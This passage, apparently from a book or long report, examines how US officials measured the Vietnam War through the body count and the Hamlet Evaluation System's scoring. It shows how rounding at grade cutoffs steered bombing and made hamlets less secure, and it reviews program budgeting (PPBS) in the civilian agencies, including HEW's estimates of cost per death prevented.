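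The Nation's *The Vietnam Exposé That Wasn't* gives a figure of 14.5 bodies for each captured weapon. Weapons were a good check on the body count because they were much harder to invent. An anonymous sergeant told the Army's leaders in a 1970 letter that anyone who reported a weapon had to hand it in. His unit therefore said the missing weapons had been destroyed or had fallen into canals, even in the dry season, when many of the canals were empty.

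The ratio alone cannot show how many of the dead were civilians. MACV told *Newsweek* in 1971 that many of the dead were unarmed guerrillas, and that helicopters had inflicted a high proportion of the casualties, often at night. Troops on foot would have struggled to collect weapons after such attacks. But *Newsweek*'s sources said the guerrillas had plenty of weapons. Records from one provincial hospital also showed that American fire had wounded 76 percent of the 1,882 injured civilians treated there during the operation.

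The Army's own Inspector General reached a similar view in 1972. According to the obituary reprinted in *Ewell, Julian J*, he reported that nobody could determine the precise number, but that there was "a fairly solid case" for 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties, a term that can include the wounded. An American official separately told *Newsweek* that as many as 5,000 of the dead were civilians, which would be almost half the division's count.

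The sergeant knew of no direct order to shoot civilians. He described commanders who demanded bodies, and troops who shot anyone who ran away, including farmers frightened by a helicopter overhead. The Army's acting general counsel had an experienced Vietnam veteran review the sergeant's first letter for plausibility. The reviewer noted that commanders sometimes tied rest periods and decorations to the body count, and wrote that the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to list every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, "would seem to be practically irresistible". The Army never properly investigated the letter. In April 1969, while the operation was still under way, the Army had promoted Ewell to lead its largest combat command in Vietnam.

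Ewell and his former chief of staff, Ira Hunt, denied that they had been obsessed with the body count and said their methods had made the war less brutal for the South Vietnamese. The Army published their account of those methods as *Sharpening the Combat Edge: The Use of Analysis to Reinforce Military Judgment* (Ewell and Hunt, 1974). In the preface, Ewell and Hunt concede that in many cases they could not determine exactly what had made their operations go so well. That is a serious gap in a book about analysis, especially since the main evidence that the operations had gone well was the body count.

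In the Delta, false reporting and a poor proxy reinforced each other. Listing a dead farmer as a guerrilla was a false report, but rewarding soldiers for high counts gave them a reason to shoot him. Rewards can also distort behaviour when every figure is true. Moïse reports that in 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched. The patrols moved to waters crowded with boats and away from areas where they were more likely to find guerrilla activity.

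### What an accurate count would have shown

Even an accurate body count would have served Westmoreland's strategy only if his troops could raise it when they chose. In May 1967, the Systems Analysis office tested whether they could. Its analysts used detailed accounts compiled by two writers working for the armed services. They took 56 fights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon, and sorted them by how they had begun.

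| How the fight began | Fights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked a defended American position | 17 | 30% |
| Enemy ambushed or encircled a moving American unit | 13 | 23% |
| Enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 | 13% |
| American unit was surprised by a dug-in enemy | 7 | 13% |
| American unit knowingly attacked a dug-in enemy | 3 | 5% |
| American unit ambushed the enemy | 5 | 9% |
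| Both sides were surprised | 4 | 7% |

The communists chose to stand and fight in the 47 fights in the first five rows, or 84 percent of the total. They usually lost these fights badly. If their losses became unacceptable, the analysts argued, they could avoid combat, rely on mortars and rockets, or go back to small guerrilla actions. Unless American tactics changed, "a strategy of attrition cannot be prosecuted successfully".

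Fifty-six fights are a small sample, and the 84 percent includes three that the Americans started with a good idea of what they faced. The enemy attacked or ambushed the Americans in 66 percent of the fights. But an Army study of different battles, from late 1965 and early 1966, found that the enemy had started even more of the fights, 88 percent. The office also read the reports on 77 American operations. Most of the enemy deaths and captures in those reports had no usable explanation. Of those that did, 62 percent came in actions the enemy had sought.

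In September 1968 the office used a statistical test to examine which side controlled the pace of the war. Deaths on both sides should have risen in months with more allied operations if the Americans and their allies controlled it, or in months with more communist attacks if the communists did. The analysts compared monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968. Communist attack rates explained 84 percent of the variation in communist combat deaths and 87 percent of the variation in American combat deaths. The number of large allied operations explained almost none of the variation on either side.

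This result does not depend on the body count, because the closest relationship was with American deaths, which the military recorded quite accurately. But "explained" means only that the two figures rose and fell together. The analysts acknowledged that for attacks alone to account for most of the communist dead, about 206 communists would have to die in each large attack and 30 in each small one. They thought that many of the deaths had come during American operations, in months when the enemy was also more willing to stand and fight.

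Estimates of communist replacements, the other side of the crossover equation, were no more encouraging. The office calculated that the communists could replace losses at the rate of early 1968, when the fighting was the heaviest of the war up to then, for at least three more years. According to the CIA's *The Attrition of Vietnamese Communist Forces, 1968-1969*, North Vietnam had a civilian labour force of 9.8 million, while the communist forces in the South and their whole support base numbered roughly 500,000.

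Another study, in May 1969, covered 68 fights and used a stricter test, crediting the Americans with the initiative whenever they had knowingly attacked a fixed position. The communists still began 68 percent of the fights, and those fights accounted for 77 percent of their dead. They could have avoided 63 percent of their losses by not attacking American bases, landing zones and moving units.

### Rebuttals in print

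The office published these studies in the *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*, which ran to fifty issues between January 1967 and January 1972. About 350 copies of each issue went to the armed services, the commands in Saigon and the Pacific, the State Department, the CIA and the White House. The office invited criticism and printed it. Rowen had wanted rival agencies to answer each other with data, and for a few years the *Report* came close to achieving this.

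One of the Army's two objections to the 1968 study was that an enemy who uses his freedom mainly to avoid combat does not hold the initiative in any useful sense. The office replied that this might be true of a war like Korea, but that the communists were trying to outlast the United States, so the rate at which they lost men was central to their strategy.

The Army's other objection was more damaging. The analysts had counted every enemy attack separately but counted an allied operation only once, even if it led to a dozen fights. A measure that crude might fail to show a relationship that existed.

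A follow-up in January 1970, using the same kind of data for July 1968 to November 1969, partly answered this. Allied operations that made contact with the enemy now explained 66 percent of the variation in communist deaths, up from 7 percent, while enemy attacks explained only 22 percent of the variation in American deaths, down from 87 percent. The crude measure could evidently detect allied influence when there was some. The analysts suggested that American tactics had improved and that years of losses, especially in the 1968 offensives, had made the communists less effective. Attrition had therefore achieved something, although enemy attack rates still explained 77 percent of the variation in communist deaths.

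In one exchange, it was the Army that pointed out the limits of the body count to the systems analysts. In June 1967, a month after its first attack on the attrition strategy, the analysts' office proposed using many more small patrols, which would hide and call in artillery. Marine patrols like these had killed or captured 36 of the enemy for each man lost, against 6.7 in conventional operations, and the analysts projected at least 40 percent more enemy dead. The Army replied that patrols could not accurately assess the casualties from a distant bombardment. It also said that attrition was "not conclusive in determining status of progress" and that the security of the population was a better measure.

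When the office surveyed the *Report*'s readers in November 1968, 52 of the 55 who answered called it useful, but the strategy stayed much the same. Sixteen months after the first study, the office still described allied forces as operating largely on the theory that big search-and-destroy missions would give them control of the fighting. In May 1969 it repeated that a war of attrition would probably fail.

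The *Report*'s status helps to explain this. Its first page carried a disclaimer that it was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect the views of the Secretary of Defense. Its stated purpose was to improve analysis, and commanders did not have to answer its findings before launching another operation. The office had influence over weapons through the budget, but budget decisions did not settle how a battalion should look for the enemy. In the first half of 1969, President Nixon ordered commanders to be less aggressive in order to hold down American casualties, and he began to withdraw troops. The pressure that changed the fighting came from American deaths, which were known without the *Report*.

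### The popular story

Daddis wrote his study to correct the idea that the Army simply used body counts in Vietnam, which he calls an inaccurate simplification. He examines how the Army also tried to measure pacification and the training of South Vietnamese troops. He therefore rejects part of the familiar account, in which McNamara's analysts lost the war by counting bodies. Askonas, who relies heavily on Daddis, says that MACV collected more than 180 measures. He thinks its trouble was having more data than anyone could put in order, because there was no clear strategy to show which figures mattered most.

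This is a good correction to the idea that headquarters looked at only one number, but it matters less for the officers in the field. Westmoreland could read 180 measures, but a colonel with six months in command knew which one would appear in his evaluation. Askonas accepts this, and cites Speedy Express as perhaps the worst example. He suggests that the count would have stayed valuable if MACV could have collected it in secret. Secrecy would have removed the reason to cheat, but the communists could still have decided when to fight.

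McNamara's role was also mixed. He loved statistics, but Moïse describes his fury in October 1963 when State Department analysts used the kind of figures he trusted to show that the war was going badly. He asked Rusk to make sure it didn't happen again. Two months later he admitted that the analysts had been right about the trend. Moïse doubts that the military would have relied much less on statistics without McNamara, since its briefings were still full of them long after he left.

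McNamara also helped set the attrition goal at Honolulu. Fifteen months later, analysts in his own department reported that the enemy largely controlled whether MACV could meet it. They found this flaw by examining how fights started, which could not be learned from totals of enemy dead. By then MACV was also trying to measure the other Honolulu goal, the security of the population, by giving every village a score.

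## Scoring villages: the Hamlet Evaluation System

South Vietnam had more than 11,000 hamlets, small settlements that the government grouped into villages and districts. Until 1967, anyone who wanted to know how many were secure had to rely on written reports from American advisers in the provinces. Some reports ran to hundreds of pages, few commanders read them, and nobody combined them. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* quotes a 1962 memo by a Kennedy administration official who had noticed "great disparities in impressions of observers", probably because they were seeing different parts of the country. The official wanted "a system to regularize observations".

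In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA to design a rating system. He liked a paper system that the Marines used to rate villages in the north, and thought computers could extend the idea to every hamlet. Dorothy Clark and Charles Wyman, programmers from a research contractor, and George Allen, a CIA officer, built the Hamlet Evaluation System in two weeks to meet McNamara's deadline of 1 January 1967. Officials also hoped a standard form would leave less room for prejudice, since a RAND analyst had warned that many advisers judged the Vietnamese by American standards and thought them lazy or devious.

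### Eighteen grades for every hamlet

About 240 American officers, each advising a Vietnamese district chief, filled in the forms. Every month they graded each hamlet on 18 indicators, in six groups of three.

| Group | One of its three indicators |
|---|---|
| Viet Cong military activities | Military incidents affecting the hamlet |
| Viet Cong political and subversive activities | Subversive activities affecting the hamlet |
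| Security and friendly forces | The hamlet's defence plan |
| Administration and politics | The government's response to what people want |
| Health, education and welfare | Medical services |
| Economic development | Public works |

The worksheet described each grade in words. For economic programs, E meant that nothing had started, C meant that basic programs were under way and people were interested, and A meant that most programs were well advanced and people were still taking part. To get an A for military incidents, a hamlet needed a month with no Viet Cong incidents in the village, near the hamlet or on the routes to the village. Advisers also recorded how confident they were in their grades and noted problems such as corruption.

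The overall score was the average of the 18 grades, with A worth 5 and E worth 1. Suppose a hamlet gets a D on all nine security indicators in the first three groups and a B on all nine development indicators in the others. Its average is 3, a C, the same as a hamlet with a C on everything. An official who saw only the overall grade could not tell which of the two had guerrillas nearby.

### Whether other people agreed

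In 1967 MACV wanted an outside test of the system, and the Army's evaluation unit in Vietnam hired a private company, the Simulmatics Corporation, to help. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) describes how researchers interviewed advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of these, Vietnamese students separately questioned 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers converted the answers into grades and compared them with the advisers' own. They were testing *reliability*, meaning whether different observers gave similar grades. They could not test whether the grades were correct, because nobody had an independent measure of how secure or developed a hamlet was.

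The table shows the correlations between the advisers' grades and everyone else's. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

| Compared with | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents | 0.07 | not available | not available |

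The researchers concluded that the system was a reasonably reliable guide to security trends, and was basically sound for the whole country and for areas as small as a district. Development grades were less reliable, and the advisers were more optimistic about development than the other observers. The researchers did not assume the advisers were wrong, since residents might know less than an officer who had studied the whole district.

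Part of their case is weaker than it looks because it relies on how often the advisers' overall grade came within one letter of the other observers' grade. For residents this happened in 68.9 percent of hamlets, but they calculated that chance alone would produce 66.8 percent. More than 80 percent of the hamlets had a B or a C, so two people who knew little about a hamlet could easily give it grades within a letter of each other. The narrow range of grades also tends to lower correlations, which counts in the system's favour. The interviewers could not safely enter the worst hamlets, where everyone might have agreed.

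Many advisers could not visit every hamlet each month, although Belcher describes them doing so. Of 39 advisers, only 16 reached at least 80 percent of their hamlets, and 13 reached fewer than 60 percent. Most had no training in Vietnamese, and 70 percent said their only sources for some information, apart from their own observations, were Vietnamese. Advisers who had studied the language agreed with the study's analysts in 14 of 16 districts, compared with 6 of 12 for the rest. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the quality of a grade depended heavily on who gave it.

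The form also caused rating errors. Under medical services, the worksheet mentioned only visits by mobile medical teams, while a separate guide explained that a nearby clinic counted as well. Some advisers read only the worksheet and gave an E to hamlets a short ride from a good government clinic.

Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers were inflating their grades to please their superiors. Officials in the provinces denied using the scores to judge advisers' performance, and only one of the 40 advisers said he considered his superior's likely reaction. Grades also did not rise steadily over an adviser's tour. The advisers' anonymity makes their answers more believable, but the system was less than a year old and few commanders paid it much attention. The researchers warned that this could change as the scores became more prominent, and asked MACV to reward candour and accuracy instead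 of progress.

They also warned that the system was not yet reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet. Yet on the next page they suggested that advisers could use it to identify priority areas for military operations.

### A national figure for progress

Clark and Wyman designed the system so that a computer could combine the hamlet scores into a single indicator for the country. Officials wanted to know what share of the population was secure and whether that share had risen since the previous month. Belcher concludes that the Johnson administration's wish for one simple measure misled officials and the public about the war. The people running the war, the anti-war movement and an increasingly sceptical press argued over the figures.

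The 1968 study helps explain how honest grades could mislead. Half of the advisers changed some of their predecessors' grades in their first month, although the hamlets may not have changed. After MACV revised the form in May 1967, between 68 and 91 percent of advisers, depending on the region, changed grades in June. Pool and colleagues proposed that advisers mark a grade with an asterisk when they had changed their minds but nothing new had happened in the hamlet. Without the asterisk, a reader of the national total could mistake the effect of a new adviser or a new form for progress in the war.

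The researchers argued that the advisers' optimism did not undermine trends, because a constant bias does not alter the direction of change. This argument gives much better support to a claim that security was improving than to a claim that a particular percentage of the population was already secure. It also holds only if the bias stays constant, which is less likely when the advisers and the form keep changing.

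### Replacing grades with questions

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017) reports that two studies in 1968 found the advisers' grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets. The government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. From July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions, some monthly and some quarterly, and a computer calculated the grades. Advisers had previously judged whether economic programs were "well advanced". Under the new system they reported, for example, how many households had access to a motor vehicle, choosing from none, a few, 10 to 40 percent, or more.

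This dealt with two weaknesses of the old form. Advisers had less to interpret, and they could not easily aim for a particular grade because the government kept the formula secret. But the answers still came from the same overworked advisers and their Vietnamese counterparts. File dates in the National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023) show that the old and new systems ran side by side until the end of 1969. The new one was revised in 1971 and lasted until January 1974.

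The computer combined the answers using *Bayes' rule*, a formula for updating probabilities as evidence comes in. It started by giving each hamlet an equal probability of belonging to each of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). For every question, the designers had estimated how likely each answer would be in each class. The following example uses two questions and invented probabilities.

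| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each class at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of the answer "no Viet Cong taxes" | 95% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Probability of each class after that answer | 38% | 32% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Chance of the answer "no armed Viet Cong seen" | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Probability of each class after both answers | 57% | 32% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

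At each step, the computer multiplies the current probability of each class by the chance that a hamlet in that class would get the answer given, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent. It then takes the average of the five classes, weighted by their probabilities, with A worth 5 points and E worth 1. Here the average is 4.44, which rounds to 4, so the hamlet gets a B.

The result depends on the estimates in the second and fourth rows. If the designers had put the chance of seeing no armed Viet Cong at 50 percent in a B hamlet and 20 percent in a C hamlet, instead of 60 and 30, the same two answers would give 4.51, and the hamlet would get an A.

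The real estimates were shaky. For one group of questions, the designers sent officers a survey telling them that they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". Their replies varied widely, and the designers threw out the most extreme and averaged the rest. The formula applied the same rule to every hamlet, which the advisers had never managed to do, but the rule was still based on officers' opinions.

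### A hundredth of a point

The computer calculated 19 of these scores for each hamlet, covering subjects from guerrilla activity to the economy. It rounded each to a whole number, then combined the rounded scores two or three at a time until one was left. It combined two scores by averaging them and rounding down. Dell and Querubin illustrate the effect with a simplified case of a hamlet with only two scores.

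| | First hamlet | Second hamlet |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 4.70, rounds to 5 (A) | 4.70, rounds to 5 (A) |
| Second score | 4.49, rounds to 4 (B) | 4.50, rounds to 5 (A) |
| Average of the rounded scores | 4.5 | 5 |
| Final grade | B | A |

The hamlets differ by a hundredth of a point on one score, far less than anyone could measure. But military planners saw only each hamlet's final letter, so they couldn't tell that the first hamlet had almost received an A. The same problem can arise for an AI model whose test score falls close to a threshold.

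When planners chose where to send aircraft, a hamlet's letter grade was one of several things they considered, along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops. A low grade made a strike more likely but did not trigger one automatically. Corps commanders planned many of the strikes in advance to fill a quota. Until 1968, planners had to answer a detailed list of questions before they assigned a strike, but the military shortened this procedure as the air war grew.

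### What happened on either side of the line

This created a natural experiment, in which similar places receive different treatment by chance, as if a researcher had drawn lots. If hamlets just above and just below a rounding point were otherwise alike, the difference in bombing could explain any later difference between them.

To find these hamlets, Dell and Querubin needed the exact scores, which the computer had never printed or saved. They found the tables of probabilities among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an Army base in Washington. The advisers' answers had survived on computer tapes that lawyers subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM. With the tables and the answers, the economists could recalculate every score and measure how far each hamlet was from the nearest dividing line.

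In the quarter after the computer assigned a grade, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cutoff between grades than for those just above it. The sample average was 28 percent. From then until the Americans withdrew, the gap averaged 4.4 points. Hamlets that narrowly missed an A and got a B had about a 10 percent chance of a strike in a given month, compared with 5 percent for those that narrowly got an A.

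Dell and Querubin used these gaps to estimate what would happen if a hamlet went from no strikes to the average level for the rest of the war.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | 38% | up 27 points |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | up 15 points |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | up 9 points |
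| Local government collects taxes regularly | 70% | down 25 points |
| People taking part in civic organisations | 29% | down 13 points |

The bombing also made the Viet Cong's political organisation 25 percentage points more likely to be active and reduced access to primary school by 16 percentage points. Guerrilla squads were made up of local villagers, so the increase did not come only from fighters moving in from elsewhere. Nearby villages did not become safer. Dell and Querubin think the main reason was anger, because insurgents were hard to find from the air and strikes that hit civilians gave people a reason to join the insurgency.

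The damage then lowered the hamlet's next score, which made another strike more likely. Each new grade could be accurate even though the response to the previous one had helped cause the worsening security it measured. Planners who read the grades as a measure of enemy strength would see good reason to keep bombing.

### How strong the evidence is

Several checks support the comparison. Hamlets on either side of the lines had suffered similar levels of bombing and Viet Cong attacks beforehand. In 1969, when nobody sent the computer's scores to planners, falling just below a line made no difference to later bombing. Nobody could have manipulated a score to move a hamlet across a line, because nobody saw the decimal scores. Dell and Querubin also found that the grade had no immediate effect on ground operations, naval attacks or aid teams, so something other than the strikes is unlikely to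 explain the results.

A bigger worry is that most of the outcome data come from the advisers' questionnaires. An adviser might have reported more Viet Cong activity in a bombed hamlet to justify the bombing. But the armed forces' separate records show more American ground operations around heavily bombed hamlets later in the war, as one would expect if security had got worse. Opinion surveys by Vietnamese interviewers also suggest that it did, although few of the surveyed hamlets lay near a line.

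The size of the effects is much less certain than their direction. Crossing a line changed the share of months with strikes by 4.4 points. The effects in the table are extrapolated to a change of 26 points, about six times as large, on the assumption that each extra month of strikes does about the same damage. Dell and Querubin's summary measure of security falls by 17 points with average bombing, but by the usual statistical standard their data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 4 to 29 points.

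The results apply to hamlets where the grade changed the bombing decision. Planners with good intelligence about a Viet Cong base would have bombed it whatever the grade, and such strikes may have worked better. About 80 percent of the hamlets in the comparison were near the cutoffs between grades A and B or B and C, so the comparison provides little evidence about the most dangerous hamlets. It also cannot show what the air war achieved as a whole, or whether using the grades differently would have worked better.

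Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between regions under Marine and Army command. The Marines relied more on aid and on small units living in villages, while the Army relied more on firepower. Hamlets on the Marine side had fewer Viet Cong attacks and better access to schools and health care. This fits the bombing results, but it is weaker evidence because the two services differed in other ways.

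As with attrition, the theory behind the score was wrong. A more accurate score would have sent more of the strikes to hamlets where the Viet Cong were strong, but in the hamlets Dell and Querubin could study, bombing tended to make the Viet Cong stronger.

### The case for the system and the case against

Even so, the Hamlet Evaluation System has serious defenders. Belcher reports that a 1972 review for ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, called it well designed despite the rush to introduce it. South Vietnam had no reliable census, so the system's files became the only comprehensive record of where people lived.

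Scholars still use the data. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) used it in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* to study why civilians died in some places and not others. They found that killings depended on how much control each side had over an area, as researchers had predicted from theory. This pattern would have been unlikely to appear if the ratings had been mostly invented.

Dell and Querubin also defend the data. David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a memoir that overworked officers filled in the forms hastily or left them to subordinates, and raised the scores over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste was probably common, but point out that scores tended to fall during the years they studied. This makes widespread inflation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since conditions could have worsened faster than the scores did. They also cite Daddis, who thought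 the main failing was that officials relied too much on summary figures and didn't ask carefully what the figures meant for policy, rather than a lack of effort by the people collecting the data.

As with the body count, errors that cancel out across thousands of cases can still mislead someone judging a single case, such as a planner choosing a hamlet to bomb. So the evidence that the data are good enough for research does not show that they were good enough for targeting.

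In *Embracing the Fog of War*, a RAND study of how armies assess counterinsurgency campaigns, Connable (2012) objects to central scoring itself. Drawing mainly on Vietnam and Afghanistan, he argues that such wars are too unpredictable and vary too much from place to place for headquarters to judge them by adding up standard figures. For example, a month without attacks may mean that the government has secured a hamlet, or that the Viet Cong control it so firmly that they have no need to fight.

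His alternative is *contextual assessment*, in which local units explain in writing how their area is changing and use figures where they help. An officer could then explain why a hamlet was quiet, which a letter grade did not allow. Each higher headquarters adds its own analysis and keeps the local reports available, so a general who doubts a conclusion can see where it came from.

But written reports would bring back some of the difficulties that led McNamara to ask for a scoring system. They take time to read and are harder to compare than answers on a form, and the people who write them can be as biased or poorly informed as an adviser filling in a form. Dell and Querubin needed advisers' answers to the same questions about thousands of hamlets, month after month, to discover that the bombing had backfired. The government had those answers and the secret formula during the war, so its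 own analysts could have looked for the same pattern.

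## Program budgeting in the civilian agencies, 1965 to 1971

President Johnson ordered the civilian agencies to adopt the Pentagon's program budgeting system all at once. In 1967, their officials were writing program memoranda about schools, farms and hospitals.

Most civilian agencies had neither the Pentagon's stock of earlier studies nor a head as keen on analysis as McNamara, and they varied widely, from the Department of Agriculture to the space agency. Harry Havens worked at the Bureau of the Budget and its successor for ten years, then moved to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In *Looking Back at PPBS*, Havens (1977) recalled that the government launched the system without adequate planning and gave too little thought to agencies' existing budget process.

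Havens thought reforms like this went through a predictable cycle. Someone has a useful idea about how to allocate money, and its supporters oversell it to win acceptance. The government adopts it, the answers turn out to be "a little fuzzy and uncertain", and people blame the technique for failing to do what nobody should have expected of it. Johnson's promise of a revolution set PPBS up for this kind of disappointment.

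### Three agencies out of sixteen

In 1969 Keith Marvin of the GAO and Andrew Rouse of the Budget Bureau published *The Status of PPB in Federal Agencies* in the same congressional collection as Enthoven's defence of the Pentagon's record. Drawing on more than 400 interviews and a comparison of 16 domestic agencies, they found that only three of the 16 had made substantial progress, although the government had the equivalent of about 2,500 full-time staff working on the system.

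Rouse's employer had been promoting PPBS, so he had little reason to understate its success. But four years is a short time for an agency to hire analysts, collect data and finish studies that might change a budget. The survey is strong evidence that the rollout had gone badly by 1969, but we can infer less from it about what the agencies could have achieved by 1975.

Marvin and Rouse found that the attitude of the agency's head mattered more than any other factor. Enthoven thought the same was true of the Pentagon. This may be partly because agency heads are more likely to be enthusiastic when their agencies' programs are easy to analyse. With 16 agencies and three successes, it's hard to separate the two explanations. Either way, it was a problem for a government-wide order, because Johnson could not make agency heads interested in the memoranda he required their agencies to submit.

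### Counting trainees

Marvin and Rouse also found that agencies often couldn't define the benefits of their programs, so they counted intermediate outputs, the things a program produces on the way to its goal. For example, a job-training program exists to get people into work, but its managers can count trainees much more easily than they can find out who would have stayed unemployed without the course.

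Suppose an agency has two training centres with the same budget.

| | First centre | Second centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| People trained | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cost per person trained | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| People in work who would otherwise be unemployed | 100 | 200 |
| Cost per additional person in work | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The first centre is half as good as the second, but an analyst who has only the first three rows will recommend it because it looks twice as good. The arithmetic is correct and nobody has cheated. A careful reader might not notice the mistake, because a table of costs per trainee looks just like a proper analysis of cost and effectiveness.

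Intermediate outputs are sometimes good enough. If doctors already know how much protection a vaccine gives, a health agency can count vaccinations and estimate how much disease it has prevented. Output measures are unreliable when nobody has established how the output relates to the goal. The Pentagon had this problem with assured destruction, but it could at least use weapons tests to estimate the damage. Many civilian agencies didn't have comparable evidence about what their programs did.

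### Why defence was a bad model

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, wanted more analysis in government and thought PPBS was hindering it. In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), he argued that the government had misunderstood why the method worked in the Pentagon. The analysts there were talented and had spent years at RAND thinking about defence. They shared a vocabulary, dealt with fairly few participants and worked for leaders who understood what they were doing. The armed services also already had planning staffs. In his view, good analysis had made the Pentagon's program budget possible, and an agency would not get good analysis by copying the budget format.

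Wildavsky also argued that nobody knew how to do program budgeting. An order to adopt it was in effect an order to find better policies, and there was no procedure for that. The Budget Bureau could specify a memorandum's headings, but not how to find out whether a reading program taught children to read. Agencies therefore produced many figures before they understood their programs well enough to know which figures mattered. He reported that neither the agency heads nor the Bureau's examiners found this material very useful.

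His claim that nobody knew how to do program budgeting is too strong if it means that no agency produced useful analysis, since Marvin and Rouse had found three that were making real progress. It is much more convincing as a criticism of the mandate, because the Bureau's instructions applied to every agency, whether or not it had the people and knowledge to follow them. By 1968 the Bureau had begun to relax the requirement, asking for full memoranda only where there was a major issue to decide.

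Wildavsky wanted to separate policy analysis from the annual budget. Small teams would work directly for an agency's head on a few important questions, chosen because the agency had the knowledge to answer them and the power to act on the result. His plan would have required far fewer documents but left most programs unexamined, including some that an agency's head had reason to avoid examining. PPBS had at least required agencies to describe all their programs.

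The critics and defenders of the system also disagreed about politics. *On the Decline and Possible Fall of Ppbs* (Harlow, 1973) argued that the system's supporters were naive about the political process and that the system had failed for exactly the reasons its early critics had predicted. Havens accepted that some early advocates had given the impression that technicians would replace politicians, but he thought very few people had believed it. He found the idea of Lyndon Johnson giving up his political freedom to a computer "mind-boggling", since Johnson wanted the information so that he could make the decisions himself.

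Johnson's warning to the Cabinet supports Havens here, but a system can be politically naive without taking decisions away from anyone. Under PPBS, agencies were supposed to state their objectives precisely and write down the options they had rejected. Members of Congress can often support the same program for different reasons, one because it helps poor children and another because it pays teachers in the member's district. A precise objective may lose the program one of those votes. A written list of rejected options also gives the program's opponents a starting point for their case. Some officials who avoided clear statements probably understood their programs well.

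### Where money was a poor handle

In *PPBS and Foreign Affairs*, a 1968 memorandum for a Senate subcommittee, the former RAND economist Thomas Schelling questioned whether a budget was a useful tool for directing foreign policy at all.

McNamara could control the armed forces largely through their budgets, because they could not field weapons that the department did not buy. Many of the most important decisions in foreign affairs, such as whether to recognise a new government, cost almost nothing. Comparing the costs of the alternatives is therefore much less useful for deciding how to respond to a coup than for choosing between two bombers.

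Foreign policy spending was also divided among several departments and agencies. They paid for military aid, economic aid, broadcasting and intelligence, and the Secretary of State didn't control most of their budgets. An analyst could add up everything the government spent on one country, but nobody below the President had clear authority to move money from one agency's program there to another's. McNamara had not faced this obstacle, because the Army, Navy and Air Force all worked for him.

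Schelling thought the method could be a powerful tool for someone with the authority to use it, and that it could help with the parts of foreign affairs that were mostly about spending, such as aid. Johnson's order, however, had treated budgeting as the natural way to approach every agency's decisions.

### What worked at Health, Education, and Welfare

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) was one of the harder places to try the system, because a child's learning is much harder to measure than a stock of missiles. But HEW had two of the advantages Wildavsky listed. John Gardner, who became its Secretary in 1965, wanted analysis and hired William Gorham from the Pentagon to set up an office for it. The economist Alice Rivlin joined Gorham in 1966 and later took over the office.

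Rivlin described what the analysts had learned in a paper for the 1969 congressional collection and then in a book, *Systematic Thinking for Social Action* (1971). She sorted the results by the kind of question they had tried to answer. They had made considerable progress in identifying who had a problem, such as poverty or poor health, and in estimating who would gain from a proposed program and who would pay for it. For example, they could use survey data to compare how many families different versions of a cash assistance plan would help and how much each version would cost. This was useful to a Secretary and required no theory about how to change people's lives, because the immediate effect of cash assistance is to raise a family's income.

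The analysts had made much less progress with two other questions. They could not tell whether a million dollars would do more good if HEW spent it on curing cancer or on teaching poor children to read, since the answer depends on how one values the two. They also did not know how to produce better education or health care, and they found very little evidence about which teaching methods worked.

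Other studies fell between these extremes and compared programs with similar goals. Robert Grosse, one of HEW's health planners, published some of the results in *Problems of Resource Allocation in Health* (1969). Analysts had estimated what the department would spend on each program over five years and how many deaths the program would prevent.

| Program | Cost to HEW | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
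|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting the use of seat belts | $2.0 million | 22,930 | $87 |
| Cervical cancer | $118.7 million | 34,200 | $3,470 |
| Breast cancer | $22.5 million | 2,936 | $7,663 |
| Tuberculosis | $130.0 million | 5,700 | $22,807 |
| Cancer of the colon and rectum | $7.3 million | 170 | $42,944 |

Johnson had hoped for comparisons like these. A Secretary could not see from the old budget that a dollar spent on cervical cancer might save more than ten times as many lives as one spent on colon cancer. The gaps between programs are so large that moderate errors in the estimates would not change their ranking. If a seat-belt campaign saved only a hundredth of the estimated number of lives, it would cost about $8,700 per death prevented, still much less than the figure for tuberculosis.

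But the seat-belt estimate depended on people changing their behaviour because the government asked them to. HEW's table gave the number of lives saved to the nearest ten, though nobody had measured the campaign's effect. A few years later, Leon Robertson and colleagues tested a similar kind of campaign for *A Controlled Study of the Effect of Television Messages on Safety Belt Use* (1974). They showed seat-belt messages for nine months to homes on one of a community's two television cables, then observed drivers from both groups of homes and found no difference in how many wore belts. A different campaign might have done better, but the program with the best ratio in HEW's table had the weakest evidence.

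The measure also left out nonfatal illness. Arthritis disables many people but causes few deaths, so a program to treat it would rank very low on this list. HEW's analysts knew this and considered nonfatal illness separately, but a Secretary who saw only the last column of the table would not have known to ask about it.

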